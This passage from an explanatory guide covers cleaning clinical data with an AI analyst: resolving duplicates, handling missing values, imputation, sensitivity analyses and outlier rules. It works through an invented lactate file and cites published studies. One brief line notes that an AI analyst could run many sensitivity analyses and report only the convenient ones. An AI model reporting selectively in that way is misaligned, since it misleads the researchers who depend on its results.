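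A study that compares groups needs these error rates for each group separately. If the code misses more duplicates among migrants, for example, their patient count will be too high. If it misses more of their links to a death register, their death rate will be too low.

### Resolving the duplicates in the lactate file

The invented lactate file has reliable patient numbers, so it needs no fuzzy matching. Suppose it lists each patient's rows by admission date and then by export date. An AI analyst could reasonably write any of these four rules:

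| Rule | Rows left | Deaths | Share who died | Fault |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Remove exact copies | 1,040 | 98 | 9.4% | 20 outdated copies and 20 readmissions remain |
| Keep the first row per patient | 1,000 | 78 | 7.8% | 20 deaths are missing |
| Keep the last row per patient | 1,000 | 98 | 9.8% | 20 readmissions replace first admissions |
| Match on patient and admission date, keep the latest copy, then take the first admission | 1,000 | 98 | 9.8% | None |

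Exact matching removes only the 20 copies that did not change between exports. The extra rows it leaves make the death rate too low.

Keeping the first row per patient gives the expected 1,000 rows, so it passes a simple row count. But it misses the 20 deaths that occurred after the first export. It removes only 60 of the 1,060 rows, far too few to trigger a warning from Khurana's monitor.

Keeping the last row per patient gives the correct number of rows, number of deaths and share who died. However, 20 patients now have a lactate value, or a blank, from a later admission, which can distort the comparison between lactate and death. To find this error, the script has to check that each remaining row has the patient's earliest admission date.

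The fourth rule keeps the latest copy of each admission, which leaves 1,020 admissions, and then keeps the first admission for each of the 1,000 patients. If the code picks the first row per patient before it chooses between copies, the 20 deaths are dropped again. The change log should list 40 copies and 20 readmissions, which account for all 60 removed rows.

The latest copy is the right one to keep because the hospital added the deaths after the first export. A later export could also have lost a value, so a reviewer should check which fields differ within each pair of copies. Matching on admission date can mistake separate stays for duplicates, because a patient can be admitted, sent home and readmitted on the same day. If the hospital gives every stay its own number, matching on that number is safer.

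Another study may need the earliest record instead. In the English contact-tracing data, people who tested positive several times had several records. Findlater and colleagues kept each person's record with the earliest test date because tracing should have begun after the first positive result.

### What a script can check and what needs a person

A script can do all the counting, but it needs expected numbers and rules from someone who knows how the data came about.

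| Stage | Script | Person |
|---|---|---|
| Import | Counts rows and distinct patients and compares them with the expected totals | Gets those totals from the data's source and states what one row stands for |
| Merge | Checks for repeated values in the linking column, lists unmatched rows and stops if the total is wrong | Chooses the linking column and decides whether unmatched patients stay in the study |
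| Duplicate search | Lists possible copies and the fields that differ | Decides whether they are copies or separate events, and which copy to trust |
| Final table | Confirms one row per patient and compares the removed rows with the change log | Compares some removed and some remaining rows with the original records |

If there are only 40 duplicates, a reviewer can look at every pair. In a large registry, the reviewer can check a random sample of the merges. If a sample of 60 merges contains no mistakes, the true error rate could still be as high as about 5%. Lowering that limit to 1% would take a sample of about 300 with no mistakes. The reviewer also needs a sample of pairs that narrowly failed to match, because missed duplicates do not appear among the merges.

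When the researcher links two files, a script can estimate the number of false links with a method that Robach and colleagues developed. The script adds invented people to one of the files, and any link to an invented person must be false. Suppose it adds 1,000 invented people to a file of 10,000 and the linkage matches 20 of them. There are ten times as many real records, so they probably have about 200 false links. If the linkage made 4,000 links between real records, about 5% of them are false. The invented people have to resemble the real people who have no match in the other file, or the estimate will be wrong.

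People can also make mistakes when deciding whether records match. The reviewers in Barboi's study worked in pairs and agreed on 96.1% of cases, and a third person settled the rest. Two people should therefore judge the doubtful pairs of records separately, without seeing the AI analyst's decision. They may need names and addresses, which hospitals usually remove before sharing data for research. If so, hospital staff have to do the review and send back only the decisions.

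## Missing values

With the duplicates resolved, the invented file has 1,000 rows, one for each patient's first admission. The next run deals with missing lactate values. The researcher needs to know which values are missing, why, and what to do about them. An AI analyst can find most of them using the file and the data dictionary, and it can apply any standard remedy. But the right remedy depends on why the values are missing, which the file rarely shows.

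### Finding the missing values

An automated count of blanks finds 388 missing lactate values (38.8%), but it misses 12 spoiled samples entered as 999. The true number is 400 (40.0%). The error in the percentage is small, but treating the 999s as real measurements would greatly inflate the mean.

A zero can also stand for a missing value. A blood pressure of 0 in a patient who was discharged alive means that nobody entered a reading, whereas 0 cigarettes a day is a real answer. Importing the data can also create missing values. Laboratories often report a very low result as text, such as "<0.5", and code that converts the column to numbers may turn that text into a blank. The file then loses its lowest results, so the script should count the blanks before and after the conversion.

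Current AI systems can easily count blanks. *Can large language models accurately compute descriptive statistics from structured datasets?* found that ChatGPT and Claude both counted them accurately in small and medium-sized datasets. AI systems do much worse when they have to notice a disguised problem and decide how to handle it.

Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Errors in LLM-Based Question Answering over Imperfect Tables*, tested LLM question answering on 313 tables built from 53 questions and 27 public datasets. Most tables contained one type of planted error, such as blank cells, outliers or "bad values" (which include codes such as −1 and 9999). The model Qwen Plus wrote and ran code to answer the questions. It had instructions to look for such codes and a list of suspicious rows from five earlier inspections.

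| Type of table | Correct answers out of 53, across four versions of the setup |
|---|---:|
| Clean | 46–49 |
| Blank cells | 25–31 |
| Bad values, including codes | 25–28 |

More detailed rules, including a reminder that numeric codes stay numeric after conversion, produced five or six more correct answers on the tables with blank cells but no gain on the tables with bad values. The study has no separate score for missing-value codes.

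In another experiment, three models answered questions about three versions of 154 of the tables: the original, one with every relevant error marked, and one in which the researchers' reviewers had repaired the errors. GPT-5 Mini, running code, got 47.4% right on the original tables, 58.4% on the marked ones and 97.4% on the repaired ones. The other two models also gained far more from the repairs than from the marks, and the gains from marking were small enough to be due to chance.

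Stronger models than these were available in 2026, and few of the tables held health data. The scoring also counts leaving out the row as the right response to an unrecoverable value. That makes sense for a question with one correct answer, but in a medical study, leaving out the row may bias the result.

Models also miss blanks when they read a table directly instead of searching it with code, which finds blanks wherever they are. Zhang and colleagues emptied three relevant cells in each of 41 tables. Qwen-Turbo found all three in 80.5% of attempts when the affected rows were close together, but in 48.0% when they were far apart.

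The researcher should ask for a script that lists, for every column, the number of blanks, the count of each code in the data dictionary, the values outside the plausible range, and the ten most common values. Undocumented codes often show up among the most common values, and a person who knows the data then decides which of those values are codes.

### Why the values are missing

The missingness mechanism is the reason values are absent, and whether that reason is related to the values or to the outcome. Sterne, White and colleagues (2009), in *Multiple imputation for missing data in epidemiological and clinical research*, explain the three standard categories using blood pressure:

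- Missing completely at random: the missing values do not differ systematically from the measured ones. For example, an automatic monitor breaks down and some patients go unmeasured.
- Missing at random: the missing values differ from the measured ones, but other recorded data explain the difference. Younger people may have lower blood pressure and also have it measured less often. Among people of the same age, the missing and measured values are alike.
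- Missing not at random: the missing values differ from the measured ones even after accounting for everything on record. High blood pressure may give people headaches that make them miss the appointment at which a nurse would have measured it.

The lactate data rule out the first category, values missing completely at random, because patients with a lactate value died far more often than those without one.

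No calculation on the file can determine which of the other two categories applies, because both can produce exactly the same file. If the doctors chose whom to test using only age, blood pressure and breathing rate, all of which are in the file, the lactates are missing at random. If the doctors also considered which patients looked pale and clammy, and nobody recorded it, the untested patients would have lower lactates than tested patients with the same age, blood pressure and breathing rate. The values would then be missing not at random.

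Values in a single column can also be missing through more than one mechanism. A doctor ordered a lactate test for each of the 12 patients whose samples spoiled, so if the samples spoiled by chance, these patients probably resemble the 600 with results more than the 388 with blanks. The column that records the spoiled samples keeps the 12 distinguishable from the 388 after the code replaces the 999s with blanks.

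You can learn a lot about a patient from whether a test was ordered. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, studied 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals and 272 laboratory tests. For 233 of the tests, having the test on record was linked to the odds of being alive about three years later, whatever the result. Patients whose white blood cells were counted had 1.45 times the odds of death of those who did not have the test, after adjustment for age, sex and race.

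The time of the test was also associated with survival. Of the patients with a normal white cell count at 4 a.m., 85.4% survived, compared with 93.0% of those with an abnormally low count at 4 p.m. Doctors mostly order blood tests in the middle of the night for patients they are worried about.

For 22 tests, by contrast, patients who had the test were more likely to survive. Many of these were routine check-up tests, such as cholesterol. So a missing lactate may be a good sign and a missing cholesterol a bad one, even in the same patient. The data date from 2005–2006 and the exact figures will differ elsewhere, but an AI analyst that treats every blank in a hospital file the same way will probably mishandle some columns.

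Zhu (2026), in *When Statisticians Can Also Be AI Engineers, What Could We Build?*, argues that the AI should ask in everyday language why values are missing. If a person's step count is very low on some days, for instance, it could ask whether those were quiet days or whether the person had taken off the watch. Zhu built an assistant that asks questions of this kind about cause and effect, but did not evaluate whether it improves the analysis. Until AI systems ask such questions reliably, the researcher should include the reasons in the AI's instructions.

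### Dropping incomplete rows

A complete-case analysis drops every row with a missing value in a variable it uses. Most statistical packages do this by default, according to *A review of the reporting and handling of missing data* (Karahalios, Baglietto and colleagues, 2012). An AI analyst's script can therefore leave patients out even if no line deletes them.

In the lactate file, 600 patients have a real lactate value, and 90 of them died within 30 days (15.0%). In the whole cohort, 98 of 1,000 died (9.8%). Mortality is about 50% higher among the complete cases because doctors test the patients they are worried about.

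Calculating mortality doesn't require lactate values, so the calculation should have included all 1,000 patients. This mistake usually happens when the code removes incomplete rows near the start and uses the shortened table for everything afterwards. In Python, the command `dropna()` removes every row with a blank in any column. If each of 20 columns is missing 5% of its values, and the gaps are unrelated, only about 36% of the rows remain (0.95²⁰).

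*MUSE* (Chen, Tong and colleagues, 2026) presents a second AI system that monitors an AI analyst and warns the user about suspicious steps. In its example, a sales forecast, the analyst's code runs `dropna()` on the whole table. The system warns that this may delete usable early records, and the user chooses to keep rows with a partial history.

They also tested the system with 15 people on non-medical prediction tasks. Uninspected missing data accounted for 16% of the warnings, and unchecked assumptions about what the columns meant accounted for 56%. Participants who could ask for a repair directly from the warning fixed an average of 2.8 problems, against 0.8 for those who saw only the warning. But they mostly acted on warnings with an obvious technical fix and left those that required knowledge of the subject. Handling missing clinical data often requires such knowledge, so a warning is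 of little use unless it reaches someone who knows how the hospital works.

Requiring complete records can also change who is in the study. *Hidden in plain sight* (Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues, 2014) examined the records of 10,000 patients who had an anaesthetic. Patients with severe, life-threatening disease (class 4 on a standard health scale) had laboratory results on 5.05 times as many days as healthy patients (class 1). A rule such as "include only patients with at least five blood tests" will therefore tend to select sicker patients.

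Complete-case analysis is sometimes the right choice. *Framework for the treatment and reporting of missing data in observational studies* (Lee, Tilling and colleagues, 2021), written on behalf of the STRATOS initiative, sets out the conditions. Its estimate of an association is unbiased if the model is correct and the reasons for missing values are unrelated to the outcome after accounting for the model's other variables. If fewer than about 5% of rows are incomplete, the choice of method usually makes little difference.

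Dropping incomplete rows can leave an association unbiased even when values are missing not at random. Suppose heavy drinkers tend to skip a question about alcohol when they join a study, and researchers record liver disease ten years later. If skipping the question is unrelated to liver disease after accounting for drinking and the other variables in the model, dropping the incomplete rows does not bias the association between alcohol and liver disease. The average alcohol intake calculated from the remaining rows would still be wrong.

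The lactate data probably don't meet this condition. Doctors order the test when a patient looks likely to deteriorate, and their impression predicts death even among patients with the same lactate value. The complete-case association therefore describes the patients doctors chose to test and may not apply to everyone admitted.

If only the outcome is missing, dropping those rows is safe when the model includes everything that explains both the outcome and whether it is missing. Dropping patients still increases standard errors (the usual measure of an estimate's uncertainty), typically by about 29% when 600 of 1,000 patients remain.

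Researchers often don't explain how they handled missing data. *Analysing and reporting of observational data*, a review of 211 rheumatology studies, found no explanation in 148 of them. Of the 63 that gave one, 31 used complete-case analysis. An AI analyst that has learned from published work may well omit the explanation too.

### Filling each gap with one value

Mean filling replaces each blank with the average of the measured values, and median filling uses the middle value. Both keep every patient in the table, but they rely on a typical measured value being a fair substitute for each missing one. In the lactate file, either method would give the 400 patients without a result the typical lactate of a much sicker group.

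Filling missing values with the column's mean leaves that mean unchanged, so any error in it remains. It also makes the values look less varied than they are and usually weakens associations with other variables. The standard error of the mean equals the standard deviation (a measure of spread) divided by the square root of the number of patients. With 600 real values and 400 copies of their mean, the standard deviation shrinks to about √0.6, or 77%, of its former size. Going from 600 to 1,000 rows shrinks the standard error by the same factor again, to 60% of what it was, so the estimate looks more precise although nobody has measured anything new.

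Last value carried forward fills a gap with the same patient's previous measurement, which assumes that nothing has changed since then. Doctors often stop repeating a lactate test once a patient improves, so the last value may come from the worst day of the stay. If the code carries a lactate of 6 forward to discharge, a recovered patient appears to be in shock at discharge. The standard errors are again usually too small, because the software treats the copied value as a new measurement.

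An AI analyst may also add a yes-or-no column for whether the value was missing. This can improve a prediction because the decision to test is itself informative. But Sterne and colleagues warn that handling missing data with such a column, filling gaps with the mean, or carrying the last value forward can seriously bias an association. The column is worth keeping in the lactate file as a record of who had a test, but it does not replace the missing measurements.

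### Multiple imputation

Multiple imputation fills each gap several times with different plausible values. The variation between the filled datasets then shows how much uncertainty the gaps add. It usually works like this:

1. The code fits a model that predicts lactate from the other variables, such as age, blood pressure and whether the patient died.
2. For each missing lactate, it draws a value at random from the range the model considers plausible, and repeats this to make perhaps 20 complete datasets.
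3. It runs the planned analysis separately on each dataset.
4. It averages the 20 estimates and calculates a standard error that includes the differences between them.

The last step uses Rubin's rules. If *W* is the average of the squared standard errors, *B* is the variance of the estimates between datasets and *m* is the number of datasets, the total variance is *W* + (1 + 1/*m*)*B*. With *W* = 0.040, *B* = 0.020 and *m* = 20, the total variance is 0.061, and its square root, the standard error, is about 0.25. An analysis of only one filled dataset would typically give a standard error of about 0.20.

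The standard version assumes that values are missing at random and that the prediction model is suitable. When both assumptions hold, it can correct the bias of a complete-case analysis and use more of the data. When values are not missing at random, it can be as biased as a complete-case analysis or worse. In the alcohol example, it would introduce a bias that dropping the incomplete rows avoids.

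The model used to predict missing values must include the outcome, even though this may seem like cheating. If high lactate is associated with death, for example, a patient who died probably had a higher lactate than a similar patient who lived. Leaving death out of the model would weaken the estimated association between lactate and death.

Sterne and colleagues recount that the first published version of QRISK, a British heart-risk score, found no relation between cholesterol and heart disease. The developers had used multiple imputation to fill in missing data, including 70% of the values for one type of cholesterol, but had left heart disease out of the imputation model. They had also calculated a ratio from two imputed cholesterol values, which produced some extreme results. Only after publishing the score did they clarify that the expected association appeared in patients with complete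 data, and again once the imputation was corrected. The missing association was surprising enough to raise questions, but the same mistake might have gone unnoticed in a less familiar relationship.

An AI analyst that writes code for multiple imputation will probably use the software's default settings. *Multiple imputation of missing data under missing at random* found that these defaults, which assume straight-line relationships, can bias the result even when values are missing at random. A reviewer should read the list of variables in the imputation model, check that it includes the outcome, and compare the imputed values with the measured ones. Impossible imputed values, such as negative lactate concentrations, would be a clear sign of a problem.

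Multiple imputation also helps less when the variable under study is the one with missing values. *Recovery of information from multiple imputation* (Lee and Carlin, 2012) reports simulations in which the method recovered much less information about an exposure when the exposure itself had missing values than when the covariates did. The paper recommends running a complete-case analysis alongside multiple imputation. For the lactate file, how useful the method is depends largely on how well other variables, such as breathing rate, predict lactate.

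### Filling gaps with a language model

Some researchers now use language models to estimate missing values. *Large Language Models for Missing Data Imputation* (2026) tested five models on data with 5% to 20% of values missing. Values missing not at random were the hardest to estimate. Errors increased as more values went missing, but less steeply than expected. The test used open datasets, which the models may have seen in training, so some of the estimates could be reproduced from the training data.

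Results were more encouraging in *Joint Treatment Effect Estimation from Incomplete Healthcare Data* (2026), which tested imputation on healthcare data with between 30% and 80% of values missing not at random. An imputation method driven by GPT-5.4 had the best average rank of six methods, and last value carried forward had the worst. GPT-5.4's average error rose only from 1.91 to 2.06 as the missing share increased. When more than 50% of values were missing, only the language-model methods still recovered the treatment effect well.

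These are good results, but the six methods did not include standard multiple imputation. The test also compared each estimate with a known true value, which nobody has for the gaps in a real hospital file. A model cannot learn from the file alone how the unmeasured patients differ. If the language model supplies one value per gap, the standard errors will be too small, as they are with mean filling.

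Finding a missing measurement is better than estimating it. A missing lactate result, for example, may be in a scanned letter, a nurse's note or another laboratory's system. *Using large language models to enhance clinically-driven missing data recovery algorithms* (Lotspeich, Collins and colleagues, 2026) applies language models to recovering missing values from health records. Each recovered value still needs a reference to its source so that a person can check it.

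### What to ask, and which sensitivity analysis to request

Before choosing a method, the researcher should answer these questions, with help from someone who collected or entered the data:

- What do each code, zero and blank mean in this column, and did the meaning change over time or between hospitals?
- Who decided whether to take the measurement, and what did they know about the patient?
- Does the file contain the information they used?
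- Could the value itself, or the patient's outcome, have affected whether anyone recorded it?
- Which analyses need this variable, and which should keep every patient?
- Is the claim about all patients or only those who had the test?

The answers usually leave some doubt, so the researcher should ask for a sensitivity analysis, which repeats the calculation under different assumptions about the missing values. Suppose a cut-off for "high" lactate splits the 600 tested patients in half, with 72 deaths in the high group and 18 in the low group. The AI analyst can then recalculate the result with different assumed lactate values for the other 400 patients, of whom 8 died.

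| Assumption about the 400 patients without a value | Died, high lactate | Died, low lactate | Ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Left out (complete-case analysis) | 72/300 (24.0%) | 18/300 (6.0%) | 4.0 |
| All had low lactate | 72/300 (24.0%) | 26/700 (3.7%) | 6.5 |
| 100 had high lactate, and 4 of them died | 76/400 (19.0%) | 22/600 (3.7%) | 5.2 |
| All had high lactate | 80/700 (11.4%) | 18/300 (6.0%) | 1.9 |
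| The 392 survivors had high lactate and the 8 who died had low | 72/692 (10.4%) | 26/308 (8.4%) | 1.2 |

Even in the last row, which is the least favourable case possible, the risk of death is higher in the high-lactate group. The missing values therefore cannot reverse the direction of the association in this file, though chance still could in the least favourable cases. The size of the association is much less certain. The second and third rows are the most believable because doctors mostly skipped the test in patients who seemed well, and both rows give a larger ratio than the complete-case analysis.

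With multiple imputation, analysts usually shift the imputed values by a chosen amount (delta) and see how the result changes. For lactate, the code could lower every imputed value by 0.5 mmol/L, then by 1. A tipping-point analysis keeps increasing delta until the conclusion changes, and a clinician then judges whether the true values could plausibly differ from the imputed ones by that much.

Lee and colleagues demonstrate this with a study of children born near Bristol in the early 1990s. They compared school results at 16 between those who smoked at 14 and those who did not. Of 14,684 adolescents, 51% had no smoking data, and only 3,153 had all the data needed for the complete-case analysis, in which smokers scored 7.9 percentage points lower. After multiple imputation, the difference was 10.8 points. Lee and colleagues trusted the imputed result more because school results were related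 to whether data were missing.

They then assumed that adolescents with missing data were more likely to smoke than the imputation model predicted. Moderate values of delta barely changed the result, which stayed between 10.7 and 11.0 points. An extreme value, at which almost everyone with missing data was counted as a smoker, reduced it to 4.3 points, but smokers did worse under every assumption.

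Such checks are rare in published work. Sterne and colleagues reviewed 59 papers from leading medical journals that used multiple imputation, and only one tested whether the missing-at-random assumption was plausible. The guideline *Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE)* recommends reporting the number of missing values in each variable and at each step, with reasons where possible. The change log can supply most of these numbers.

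An AI analyst can run dozens of sensitivity analyses in a few minutes, which makes it easy to report only the convenient ones. The researcher should write down the assumptions and the range of delta before seeing any results, and report every analysis run.

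## Outlier rules

The next run deals with extreme values. An AI analyst cleaning a column of laboratory results will often apply a rule that finds values far from the rest, and then delete them. Some, such as the 999s in the lactate column, are implausible because no living patient could have them. Others, such as a lactate of 18, are merely rare. A statistical rule measures only how far a value lies from the others, so it can't distinguish errors from rare but real values, which in medicine are often signs of disease.

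### The usual rules and what they assume

The interquartile-range rule starts from the quartiles. A quarter of the values lie below the first quartile (Q1) and a quarter lie above the third (Q3). The rule flags a value *x* if

*x* < Q1 − 1.5 × (Q3 − Q1) or *x* > Q3 + 1.5 × (Q3 − Q1).

The rule flags about 0.7% of values that follow a normal distribution (the symmetrical bell curve). It flags many more when results are lopsided, as many laboratory results are, with most patients near the healthy level and a few far above it. In the lactate file, Q1 is 1.2 and Q3 is 2.8, so the upper limit is 2.8 + 1.5 × 1.6 = 5.2. The lower limit is −1.2, and lactate cannot be negative, so the rule can only remove high values. Programs define quartiles in slightly different ways, which can move the limit. Applying the rule to the logarithms of the values suits lopsided data better and would raise the upper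 limit to about 10.

A standard-deviation rule flags values more than *k* standard deviations from the mean, usually with *k* = 3. It assumes the mean and standard deviation describe the good data, but the code calculates both from a column that still contains the errors. If the 600 real lactates have a mean of 2.6 and a standard deviation of 2.4, the upper limit should be 9.8. With the twelve 999s still in the column, the mean is about 22, the standard deviation about 138 and the limit about 437. A lactate of 18.0 typed as 180 would then pass. Language models have a similar weakness. In *Lost in the Pipeline* (2025), general-purpose models could detect planted outliers but did much worse as the number of outliers rose.

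Percentile trimming removes a fixed share of the values, such as the lowest 1% and the highest 1%, even when every value is correct. It also misses the obvious errors in the lactate column, where 999s make up 2% of the entries. The 99th percentile is therefore 999, and code that deletes everything above that percentile deletes none of them.

Fixed physiological limits come from medical knowledge rather than from the dataset being checked. *Benchmarking imputation methods on real-world clinical time series with simulated spatio-temporal missingness* used limits of 5 to 400 beats per minute for heart rate and 10% to 100% for oxygen saturation. These limits work only if the units are right and someone knows which values are possible in a living patient.

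The last common rule compares a value with the same patient's other measurements. Wang, Belitskaya-Levy and colleagues (2021), in *A statistical quality assessment method for longitudinal observations*, did this for the heights and weights of US veterans. To check a value measured at time *tᵢ*, their code gives each of the patient's measurements *yⱼ* a weight that shrinks with its distance in time, and averages them:

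*wⱼ* = e^(−|*tⱼ* − *tᵢ*|/τ), expected value = Σ*wⱼyⱼ* / Σ*wⱼ*.

It then divides the gap between the actual and expected values by its standard error, and flags the value if a gap that large would arise by chance at most 5% of the time. The constant τ sets how fast old measurements lose influence. For adult height, τ is 9.49 years, so a measurement from a year away is weighted at 90% and one from five years away at 59%. For body weight, which changes faster, τ is half a year. The rule needs at least two measurements per patient and assumes the quantity is fairly stable.

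| Rule | Limits for lactate (mmol/L) | What it flags |
|---|---|---|
| Interquartile range | −1.2 to 5.2 | The 12 codes and 60 real patients |
| Three standard deviations, codes still in | −392 to 437 | The 12 codes |
| Three standard deviations, codes already blank | −4.6 to 9.8 | Only real patients, all very ill |
| 1st to 99th percentile, codes still in | Lowest 1% to 999 | About 6 patients with low lactate, none of the codes |
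| Fixed limits, here 0.2 to 30 | 0.2 to 30 | The 12 codes |
| Patient's own trend | None | Nothing, because each patient has one value |

Code can also cap a flagged value, which means moving it to the nearest limit. The simple rules that Babli and colleagues tested capped values at the interquartile-range limits. In the lactate file, capping would turn both a real 18 and the twelve 999s from spoiled samples into 5.2, so the spoiled samples would look like results from seriously ill patients. Capping at a physiological limit has the same fault. To keep the original pattern of gaps, the main analysis in the *Benchmarking* study changed an oxygen saturation of 120% to 100%, which is a healthy reading. A second version left a blank instead, which is safer when nobody knows the true value.

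### Seventy-two outliers in the lactate file

Suppose the researcher asked the AI analyst to clean the lactate column without telling it that 999 was the code for a missing value. The system applies the interquartile-range rule and writes "72 outliers removed" in its log. The entry looks routine, but it covers both the 12 missing-value codes, which needed to be removed, and 60 real patients with a lactate above 5.2, 36 of whom died.

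| Patients with a real lactate value | Before the rule | After the rule |
|---|---:|---:|
| Number of patients | 600 | 540 |
| Died | 90 (15.0%) | 54 (10.0%) |
| Died, high lactate (upper half of the original 600) | 72/300 (24.0%) | 36/240 (15.0%) |
| Died, low lactate (lower half) | 18/300 (6.0%) | 18/300 (6.0%) |
| Ratio of the two death rates | 4.0 | 2.5 |

The 60 patients were a tenth of those tested but accounted for 40% of the deaths. Lactate predicted death most strongly in this group, so removing them makes the test look much less useful than it is. A reviewer can't see this from the remaining data, because no value is above 5.2, the chart has no stray points, and the model fits without a warning.

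If the code deletes whole rows and not just the lactate values, overall mortality also falls, from 9.8% (98 of 1,000) to 6.6% (62 of 940), even before the 12 patients with spoiled samples are excluded.

### Data in which the extreme values are errors

Keeping every value can be just as bad. *Identifying biologically implausible values in big longitudinal data* (de Mello e Silva, de Jesus Silva and colleagues, 2024) examined over 50 million height and weight records of Brazilian children under five, which health workers had entered during routine care. One record gave a boy's height as 993,900 cm, almost ten kilometres.

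The researchers converted each height to a score, the number of standard deviations above or below the World Health Organization (WHO) reference for the child's age and sex. They then removed heights with scores below −6 or above +6, and used similar limits for weight. These limits flagged about 5% of the measurements. The boys' mean height score fell from an implausible 15.40 to −0.36, slightly shorter than the reference, and their mean height fell from 136 cm to 90 cm.

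No careful researcher would have kept the raw values, but the example supports fixed limits much more than statistical rules. The standard deviation of the boys' raw heights was 5,914 cm, so a rule of three standard deviations would have accepted a height of 178 metres.

The size of the benefit also depends on the claim. The share of boys with severe stunting (a height score below −3) fell only from 4.75% to 4.36%. A height of 993,900 cm can ruin a mean, but in a percentage it counts as one child who is not stunted.

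Next, the researchers looked for values that did not fit the child's own growth. They fitted a growth curve, took the difference between each measurement and the curve, and divided it by the square root of the estimated variance. Depending on the cut-off, this flagged between 0.01% and 1.5% of the remaining measurements and changed the results little. Young children do not shrink, so they also tried a simpler check, removing any height more than 2 cm below the child's previous one. This had a larger effect, lowering the rate of severe stunting in boys from 4.32% to 3.39%.

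Part of that fall may be false because the check assumes that the earlier height is right. If the first height a nurse recorded for a child was too high, the code keeps that mistake and deletes the correct, lower height that follows, so even a rule grounded in biology can bias a result.

### Data in which the extreme values are patients

Errors as common as those in the Brazilian heights are unusual in hospital laboratory data. In *A clustering approach for detecting implausible observation values*, Estiri, Klann and Murphy (2019) studied about 720 million rows from two Boston hospitals. They used the literature and expert judgement to set plausible limits for 50 laboratory tests. Nine tests had no implausible values, and the average share in the other 41 was 0.0576%, or about one value in 1,700.

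If only 0.0576% of values are errors, most of the values that the interquartile-range rule flags are correct. The rule flags 0.7% of normally distributed values, so even if it caught every error, at most 8% of the flagged values would be errors. Skewed data lower this percentage further. However, the share of values counted as errors depends on the limits used. Babli and colleagues used published clinical ranges and classed 3.8% of the values in their Boston intensive-care data as implausible, about 65 times the 0.0576% share.

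Estiri and colleagues proposed grouping similar values and flagging only groups with very few members. This gave far fewer false alarms than rules based on standard deviations or similar distances, but it misses errors that are repeated thousands of times. On one test for troponin, a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle, it found at most 5% of the errors, because more than 39,000 values lay outside the plausible limits and formed large groups.

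Shi, Prins and colleagues (2021), in *An automated data cleaning method for Electronic Health Records*, rejected outlier rules based on the distribution of the data because their records came from Belgian general practices, where most people are healthy. If a disease is rare, the quartiles and standard deviation mostly reflect healthy people, and patients with the disease become the outliers. These rules therefore do more harm where a disease is rarer.

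Wang and colleagues measured how often such flags are wrong. Using records from about half a million veterans, they compared their rule, which is based on each patient's own trend, with one that flags values more than about two standard deviations from the population mean. Two statisticians checked the records of 100 patients by hand without seeing what either rule had flagged, and a third settled their disagreements.

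| Rule | False flags, height | False flags, weight | Errors found, height | Errors found, weight |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Distance from the population mean | 87.2% | 97.8% | 17.8% | 28.0% |
| Patient's own trend | 24.1% | 28.6% | 88.9% | 75.4% |

The population rule flagged roughly 2,200 weights in these 100 patients, of which about 50 were errors. It flags every weight recorded for a man who has weighed 380 pounds for years, but accepts a reading of 120 pounds for a patient who weighs 80. A stricter cut-off gave similar results. The discussion section lists the own-trend rule's false flags for height as 14%, but the study's other figures agree with the 24% in its table.

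The comparison probably favours the own-trend rule somewhat. The reviewers probably judged each weight against the patient's other weights, much as the rule does, and the sample excluded patients for whom the rule had flagged more than a fifth of the measurements. These two biases alone are unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

The choice of rule changed how many veterans were counted as severely obese. Without any check, 14.54% had a body-mass index (BMI, weight adjusted for height) of 40 or more at some time, which is the most severe class of obesity. The figure fell to 6.69% with the population rule and 11.39% with the own-trend rule. The population rule removed more than half of the severely obese veterans from the statistics, mostly people whose weight the hospital had probably recorded correctly.

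An own-trend rule can flag a real change as an error, because illness also breaks a trend. Wang and colleagues warn that sudden weight loss may be a sign of disease. They also advise against using the rule for quantities that change quickly, such as blood pressure in hospital patients. Lactate also changes quickly in patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

### Where fixed limits fail

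Fixed limits avoid most of these problems, but only if they exclude impossible values rather than unhealthy ones. Shi and colleagues keep two ranges for each test. The normal range describes healthy people, and the extreme range covers every value a living patient could have. For cholesterol, normal is below 200 mg/dL and the extreme limit is 1,000. A patient with readings of 189, 174 and 700 has probably fallen ill. A rule based on the patient's own trend might delete the 700, but the extreme limit keeps it. In a series of 702, 890, 970 and 1,030, the last value is probably just as real, but the extreme limit deletes it. Shi and colleagues suggest an exception for values that continue a believable series.

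Their program also takes a riskier step before it applies the extreme limit. If a value is outside the normal range, it tries moving the decimal point to bring the value closer to normal. Changing a blood pressure of 9 to 90 is sensible, but in the lactate file the same step could turn a real 18 into 1.8, so a patient in shock would appear healthy. They judged success partly by the share of values in the normal range, which for white blood cells rose from 34% to 98%. Much of that gain may come from corrected units, but a program that wrongly changed sick patients' values to normal ones would also score well on this measure.

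Limits can also go out of date. *Severe Obesity Among Children in New York City* (Day, Konty and colleagues, 2014) used growth charts based on American children measured from the 1970s to the 1990s, when far fewer were obese. The WHO limits excluded 12,302 schoolchildren in one year, of whom 5,493 had a BMI in the severely obese range. Restoring those children raised the rate of severe obesity from 5.7% to 6.6%. The 6.6% figure is an upper estimate, since some of the restored values must be errors, but all except 139 would have passed newer BMI limits from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

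The exclusions affected some groups more than others. Restoring the excluded children raised the rate by 1.53 percentage points among Black boys and by 0.10 among Asian and Pacific Islander girls. A study comparing these groups without the excluded children would have understated the difference, and a reviewer could not have detected this from the overall share excluded, which was only 2.0%.

### The calprotectin study

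Medical researchers also use the interquartile-range rule in published studies. *Faecal inflammatory protein markers in children with autism spectrum disorder* (Osredkar, Finderle and colleagues, 2026) compared 57 autistic children with their siblings on several markers, including calprotectin, a protein that white blood cells release into an inflamed gut. For each marker, the researchers applied the rule to all 114 children and dropped both siblings if either had an outlying value. For calprotectin, this removed 13 of the 57 pairs (23%), and the remaining 44 showed no significant difference (p = 0.37).

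An inflamed gut produces high calprotectin, and earlier research had left open whether a minority of autistic children have inflamed guts. A rule that removes the highest values could hide that minority, so at first it looks like a serious mistake.

However, the researchers reran the main comparisons with all 57 pairs and again found no significant differences, so their main conclusion does not depend on the outlier rule. This is expected because they used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences between siblings by size. An enormous difference counts only as the largest rank, so there was little need to remove anything. The researchers also stated the formula and the number of pairs lost for each marker, which many papers do not do.

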